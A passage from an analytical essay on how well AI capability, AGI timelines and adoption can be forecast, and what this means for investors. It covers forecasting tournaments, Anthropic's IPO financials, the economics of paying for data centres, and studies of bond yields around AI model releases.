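The superforecasters' answer on the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The four results come from the same few years and are not independent, since one unexpected advance in reasoning could have caused several of the errors. But they are still evidence against the idea that test scores are easy to predict because they follow a trend, since people with good records in other subjects did not foresee where this trend would be in three years.

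Some of the difficulty may have come from the forecasters rather than the trend. Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a rule that simply extended the recent trend. The institute thinks such simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute's newer panel may also have been too cautious. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, AI has probably done this about a year after the experts answered. The occurrence of one event given a 20% chance is weak evidence of bad calibration, but it fits the earlier errors.

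The 2022 tournament also had two questions about green technology, which have more in common with diffusion. Forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 10,000. So the same people underestimated what AI could do and overestimated how fast green technology would get cheaper and spread. But AI chatbots need far less construction than carbon capture plants, so the size of those errors is weak evidence about AI adoption.

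### AGI dates that moved

AGI dates can't be compared with outcomes, but we can see how much forecasters revise them. In the best-known case, *AI 2027*, the team estimated in February 2026 that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. The team had published the scenario 33 months before the end of 2027. At two thirds of the pace, the same progress would take about 50 months, until May 2029, which is near the start of the team's new range.

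By November, Kokotajlo was again predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027, though he may not have meant exactly the same event as AGI in the February estimate. The outlook had still moved at least two years later and then back again in about nine months. METR's measured doubling time was no shorter in November than in January, so something else must have caused the changes, such as the evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

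Forecasts from larger groups are not much steadier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Changing a forecast after new evidence is sensible, so the shift alone does not prove that the group forecasts badly. But a firm that used the 2022 date in a ten-year plan would have had to redo it a year later.

### Forecasts of adoption

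Few forecasts of AI adoption have reached their target dates. Most of the older ones are remarks by individual experts, and it can be hard to tell whether they were wrong about the technology or about its adoption. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, for example, was badly wrong about the profession but much less wrong about the technology. With self-driving cars, much of the delay came from the technology itself. Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

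American firms came close when they forecast their own use of AI six months ahead, for the second quarter of 2026. But the rate rose so little that a forecast of no change would have missed by only about three points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made longer-term adoption forecasts that people will be able to check, including one about driverless taxis. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. On a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, this requires a speed of about 0.75, which is faster than hybrid corn spread in Texas and slower than it spread in Iowa. The panel's members of the public expect 12%, which the experts' curve reaches only ten months before it reaches 20%.

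*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a page from an online prediction market, quotes the panel's experts as expecting generative AI to assist 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, up from 4% in 2025. Bettors gave the 2027 share a 14% chance of being below 5% and a 38% chance of being between 5% and 10%. That leaves a nearly 50% chance of a share above 10%, which is higher than the experts' forecast.

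This question will be resolved using the survey it names or a similar one that the institute's experts choose. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe the named survey, which they repeat every quarter, in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The survey's measures of AI use, hours worked with AI and time saved have all risen steadily, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Naming the survey matters because a forecaster who was right about one of the late-2025 surveys that TechInformed compares could be 60 points off on another.

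Even specialists find such questions hard to write. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, the paper that introduced the panel, reports that the researchers left out a question about how much school teaching time would involve AI because too many respondents had misunderstood it.

### Whether the records can be compared

A fair comparison would need forecasts of capability and adoption over the same period, with errors measured in the same unit. The 2025 survey comes closest. Its error for revenue was about as large as its largest error for a test score, and larger than its errors for the other four test scores. This is slight evidence that capability can be predicted better, but it covers only test scores, looks only one year ahead, and uses revenue as a proxy for use.

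Over three years, there are resolved forecasts for AI's test scores but none of similar quality for its adoption. The errors in the 2022 tournament were large enough that adoption could easily turn out to be more predictable. Over ten years or more, there is nothing to compare. Critics are right that nobody has shown adoption to be more predictable, but their own claim that capability is easier to predict has good support only for forecasts a year ahead, and none for the date of AGI.

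The institute's panel could eventually provide a better test. About 280 experts have taken part, along with superforecasters and members of the public, and the researchers plan monthly surveys for at least three years. The same people answer questions about capability and adoption, know in advance how each question will be settled, and earn more for accurate forecasts. By 2030, the answers to the questions about driverless taxis and work hours will be known, as will the answers to many about test scores.

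Even a clear result might not help with longer forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy over three years had almost no correlation with their views about risks up to 2100. If the same is true of forecasts for AGI, the people who best predict AI test scores over the next few years may still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do nearly everything people do.

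## What an investor needs to forecast

Investors can't wait until 2030 to find out which forecasters were right. A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to invest its clients' money and pay it back, so a company that becomes valuable in year 15 is of little use to it. Some investors conclude that they should ignore AGI and back companies that apply existing AI.

### The investors' case

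In the essay *Long AI Short AGI*, technology investors write that they are betting against a popular Silicon Valley story, in which the first company to reach AGI pulls permanently ahead and absorbs everyone else's business. They expect models to become a commodity, as computing, bandwidth and storage did, because GPT-4-level performance has already become so cheap. They also think existing models are good enough to transform most industries. If so, the profits will go to companies that own the customers, the data and "the workflow that's too painful to replace".

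One example is Tellme Networks, which automated call centres and earned more than $120 million in revenue. Tellme had no speech recognition of its own, so it paid "pennies on the dollar" for software from Nuance, the leading supplier. Nuance competed with Tellme for every contract and lost, because Tellme had better applications for each industry.

In *The Real Value of AI Isn’t General Intelligence* (2024), the venture capitalist Phin Barnes called the market for AGI surprisingly small. A manufacturer, for example, does not need the AI that controls its robot arms to write poetry. Barnes expected AGI to cost more to run than specialised models, and thought companies would adapt a good enough model to one job.

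Venture investors fund young companies, and they gain if talented founders believe them. A start-up can rent another company's model cheaply, but training a leading one costs billions, so most venture funds could not afford to back a new AGI laboratory.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has a different interest because he sells to both sides. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, an analyst asked him what AGI would do to demand. Huang said demand would grow even faster. He added that AI had arguably reached AGI already for many tasks, and that such milestones are "kind of senseless at this point". He cared more that AI does useful work at a profit, and that more chips would bring more profit. Eleven days later he announced that GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Nvidia's shares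 fell 2% on the next day of trading. Both remarks suit a company that needs its customers to keep buying chips and has invested in several AI laboratories.

### Who keeps the gains

The investors could be right about diffusion and still lose money. Suppose a new AI tool cuts the cost of handling an insurance claim from $30 to $10. The first insurer to buy it keeps most of the $20. Once every insurer has it, competition pushes premiums down and the $20 goes to policyholders. If several suppliers sell similar tools, they have to cut their prices too. AI has then spread through the industry without making much money for shareholders of the insurers or the suppliers. Gross's list of trades avoids part of this problem because it includes questions about copper and energy, which AI needs no matter who sells it.

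Start-ups that apply AI face the same competition as the laboratories. If one company can build a claims tool on a rented model in six months, so can another. *Long AI Short AGI* argues that customers, data and workflows are hard to copy. It cites Standard Oil, which it says dominated the industrial economy instead of the railways, and Stripe, Shopify and Snowflake, which it says defined the cloud era instead of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. But AWS is a poor example of infrastructure that earns little, because it has been Amazon's largest source of profit for years. *Long AI Short AGI* also acknowledges that it doesn't know who the winners will be, and that the most important AI companies have probably not been founded yet.

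So far, Anthropic has not looked like a seller of commodities. Its filing for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 gave outsiders their first full view of its accounts. Revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

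Older abilities became much cheaper during that year, but Anthropic's customers spent far more and the company's margins improved. This is evidence against the claim that models are already good enough, since customers who thought so could have switched to a cheaper model. The pattern may not last. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that competition could leave OpenAI and Anthropic "kind of like Uber and Lyft", which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

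An investor who knew the date of AGI would still not know which shares to buy. Huang expects AGI to increase demand for Nvidia's chips, but *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that AGI would make Nvidia worthless. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, and AGI could do the designing.

### Whether revenue can pay for the data centres

The speed of diffusion matters a great deal to investors who finance data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of that money goes to AI. Nvidia sold $89 billion of data centre products in three months (Estrada, 2026).

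The revenue of the two largest AI laboratories is much smaller, and some of the figures are uncertain. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's second-quarter revenue as $11.56 billion, but notes that the company left its current annualised revenue blank. The latest figure for OpenAI comes from Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources.

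| Company | Annualised revenue | Date in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $46 billion | April to June | Company filing, quarter multiplied by four |
| Anthropic | Over $65 billion | End of July | Reuters, one unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Over $40 billion | Mid-August | The Business Times |
| OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | End of September | Axios, unnamed sources |

The two companies together therefore earn between $86 billion and $135 billion a year. To justify the spending, AI companies would need to earn roughly $700 billion a year. This assumes that the $725 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and that investors want a 10% annual return. The equipment must then produce $191 billion a year after running costs. If data centre owners keep half of what they charge after running costs, they need to charge $382 billion. If their customers are AI companies that spend 55%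 of revenue on computing, as Anthropic does, that $382 billion requires the roughly $700 billion in revenue.

That is five to eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. If their revenue doubled every year, they would reach it in two and a half to three years, when the equipment would already be halfway through its life. The revenue required is probably lower, because buildings outlast chips and some of the spending serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers. But the requirement also grows each year. Nvidia expects its sales to rise by 70% in its next financial year. If all capital spending rose that fast in 2027, covering both years' spending would require about $1.9 trillion of annual revenue.

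AI could earn $1.9 trillion a year without replacing all office workers. That is about 4 to 9% of knowledge workers' pay, if they earn $20 trillion to $50 trillion a year. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending about $10,300 a year per developer on one AI tool, or 7% of the cost of a developer at $150,000 a year. The investment could therefore pay off without AGI if most offices soon spent as heavily on AI as that company did.

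The difficult part is forecasting whether revenue will arrive soon enough. If the equipment earned nothing for its first two years, it would have to earn 84% more in each of the remaining three to give investors the same return. A two-year error in a diffusion forecast might not matter to an insurer, but it could bankrupt a company that borrowed to build data centres.

Huang told analysts he had heard that investments in computing now pay for themselves in less than a year. That is hard to reconcile with the industry's total revenue. The four cloud companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, several times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, and the two laboratories pass on only part of their revenue.

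Anthropic's own commitments look more manageable, at least on average. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some contracts are conditional. Kahawatungu puts the total for the named contracts at $637 billion, and the headline figure in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) is $441 billion. If Anthropic spent $807 billion evenly over ten years, and computing stayed at 55% of revenue, it would need $147 billion in revenue a year, about three times its second-quarter rate.

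*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's reported net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, but this loss is a poor guide to whether the company can. About $72 billion of it is an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Anthropic lost only $693 million on its operations and made an operating profit in the second quarter.

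Slower growth would be a bigger concern. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. The Reuters figure of $65 billion a year at the end of July is consistent with a slowdown. Revenue rose 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, and at that pace it would have been close to $100 billion a year by then.

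### A small chance of a very large return

An investor who mainly expects diffusion may still need to think about AGI, because a small chance of an enormous gain can make up much of an investment's value. Suppose an asset returns 20 times the stake if AGI arrives while the investor holds it, and 1.2 times otherwise. If *p* is the chance of AGI in that period, the expected return is

20*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*)

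At a 5% chance of AGI, the expected payoff is 1.00 + 1.14 = 2.14 times the stake, and nearly half of it comes from the AGI case. At a 1% chance, it is 0.20 + 1.19 = 1.39 times the stake, and about a seventh comes from the AGI case.

Few forecasters could reliably tell a 1% chance of AGI from a 5% chance, yet moving from 1% to 5% raises the expected return as much as increasing the ordinary outcome from 1.2 to about 2 times the stake. So an investor could research adoption for months and still badly misjudge this asset's value.

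But the expected return can be higher than what an investor will probably get. At a 5% chance of AGI, she has a 95% chance of getting only 1.2 times her money. A common way to represent caution is to assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the investor, however rich she already is. The last column below shows the lowest guaranteed return that such an investor would accept instead of the gamble if she had all her money in it.

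| Chance of AGI | Expected return | Share from the AGI case | Equivalent certain return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 | 14% | 1.23 |
| 5% | 2.14 | 47% | 1.38 |
| 20% | 4.96 | 81% | 2.11 |

For her, the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance is worth only 0.15 times the stake, compared with 0.75 for someone who cares only about the average. The 20% row matters too, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied a chance of about 20% by 2039. They expect AGI later than most people at the laboratories do.

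AGI could also arrive without paying off for its investors. *Will all this AI investment pay off?* multiplies five rough guesses: a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, when investors might run out of patience; a 20% chance of having picked the right laboratory out of five; an 80% chance that people survive; a 90% chance that money still exists; and a 20% chance that governments let shareholders keep enough of the gain. Together these give a 2% chance that the investment pays off.

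The numbers are guesses, but an investor can use them to compare three forecasts. Being certain that AGI would arrive by 2040 would raise the 2% only to 2.9%. Knowing either which laboratory would win or that shareholders could keep the gains would raise it to 10%. On these guesses, a better date for AGI is the least useful of the three.

An investor who doubts that anyone would honour claims after AGI can reduce the 20-fold return in the same way. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her shares would still entitle her to anything, the expected return at a 5% chance of AGI falls from 2.14 to 1.64. She may also value the money less if AGI makes everyone rich.

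Other people have a reason to value it more. Someone who expects to lose her wages to AI might want shares that pay out if that happens, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. Maresca (2025) includes a similar motive in a model of the whole economy, in which households accept lower returns because owning wealth when transformative AI arrives has strategic value.

The example also assumes that only AGI could produce a very large return, which has not been true of AI companies. *Finance and AI Timelines*, written soon after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, gives Anthropic's value as $61.5 billion. Kahawatungu cites a CNBC report that investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly 16 times as much, although early investors gained less than that because the company issued new shares. Some of the rise may reflect higher hopes for AGI, but revenue also grew enormously. An investor who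 foresaw only how much companies would spend on Claude could have made almost as much as the example assumes for AGI.

That opportunity depended on the low price in 2025. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it shared financial details with them. Its products had hardly changed in that week. To profit from a forecast, an investor has to know what other investors already expect and be right where they are wrong.

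### What interest rates should show

Company valuations can show what other investors expect about AGI, but most also reflect ordinary business. *Finance and AI Timelines* avoids this problem by using Safe Superintelligence, a company that promises to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. If success would be worth $10 trillion and shareholders expected to keep all of it, that price implies at most about a 0.3% chance of success. The essay infers that investors saw AI as useful rather than transformative. But if shareholders expected to keep only a fifth of the $10 trillion, the same price would imply a chance of up to 1.6%.

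Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates instead, meaning interest rates after inflation. These do not depend on which company wins. The argument starts from what economists call the Ramsey rule, a simple version of which is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is expected consumption growth. *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. *ρ* measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, partly because they might die first.

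If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save for the future and more reason to borrow against it. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, the interest rate rises. If they expect AI to kill them, saving is pointless, so *ρ* rises, which also raises the interest rate. Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly underestimating it.

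Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, which amounts to setting *θ* to 1. Growth of 10% a year would then mean real rates of around 10%. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres, which he puts at around 2% of GDP. He considers current rates far below what explosive growth would imply, and says that the release of GPT-6 Astra hardly moved them. He forecasts a boom over the next five years that is twice as fast and twice as big as the dot-com boom.

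Interest rates can show that the market isn't confident of explosive growth, but they reveal little about whether it gives such growth a small probability. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and growth is normally 2% a year, so the 30-year real rate is 3%. Then suppose AGI might arrive in 15 years and raise growth to 10% from then on.

| Chance of AGI in 15 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
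| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.02% |
| 5% | 3.12% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is most valuable to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures have more influence on its price. Raising the chance of AGI from 1% to 5% adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the rate, which ordinary news about inflation or government debt could easily hide. The same change would raise the expected return in the earlier example from 1.39 to 2.14. An investor therefore can't use bond yields to settle how likely AGI is, the question that matters most for that asset.

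Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI only made existing goods cheaper, people who already had enough of them would have little reason to save. But if they expected AI to produce a treatment for ageing, they might save more to afford it, and interest rates could fall.

An investor who thinks the market is underestimating AGI could bet that interest rates will rise. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity loses about a quarter of its price if its yield rises by one percentage point, so an investor who has sold it short makes a profit. The bet pays off when other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AGI, while contracts are still honored. But the investor then has to predict when other investors will change their minds, as well as when AGI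 will arrive.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether AI news moves bond yields. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released major models. It measures how yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and repeats the main tests with 15-day windows.

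Yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Most of it began in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and recalculated the change in yields. In the 15-day window, the probability of chance declines in longer-term yields at least this extreme was about 4%, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. In the 30-day window it was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standards. Another test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results for both windows.

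They also sorted the releases by how forecasts of AGI changed on the prediction site Metaculus. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around those 17 and did not change significantly around the others. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 mostly moved as they did around random dates.

The decline is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts for news that AGI is closer. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth would total 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate of a rich economy. Good news about AI is unlikely to have made investors that pessimistic about growth.

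People have drawn opposite conclusions from the study. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in the title of the study's first version with "No". Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern would suggest the market had on average been disappointed. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi write that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since news about models moves the prices of assets not directly related to AI. The pattern could support that weaker claim even if nobody knows why yields fall.

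One possible reason is that AI makes US government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if markets fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. Yields could therefore fall because investors had become more optimistic about growth. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the essay's notes give a fall of 1.01 points for the same case.

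Andrews and Farboodi's other data give little support to this explanation. If government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but the price of that insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss the possibility that the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and would buy more bonds.

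The most serious challenge comes from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which added open-weight models that the first version of the study had mostly left out. Björkegren's sample has 24 closed and 23 open-weight models. In a 15-day window, long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Across all 47 models, the change was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, whereas Andrews and Farboodi did find one in their larger sample of closed models.

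The two kinds of model use similar technology, so Björkegren suggests that investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI or how it will spread. For instance, firms might borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would push interest rates up. Release dates may also coincide with other events that move the market, especially in 2025, when Andrews and Farboodi count 16 releases. With windows of 30 trading days on either side of each release, nearly every day of that year falls within at least one window.

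The bond manager PIMCO, which benefits when people buy bonds, already cites the study as evidence that AI could lower interest rates in the medium term even if it raises growth later. But if Björkegren is right, an investor who buys bonds before the next major model release also has to predict whether its developer will publish the model's parameters.
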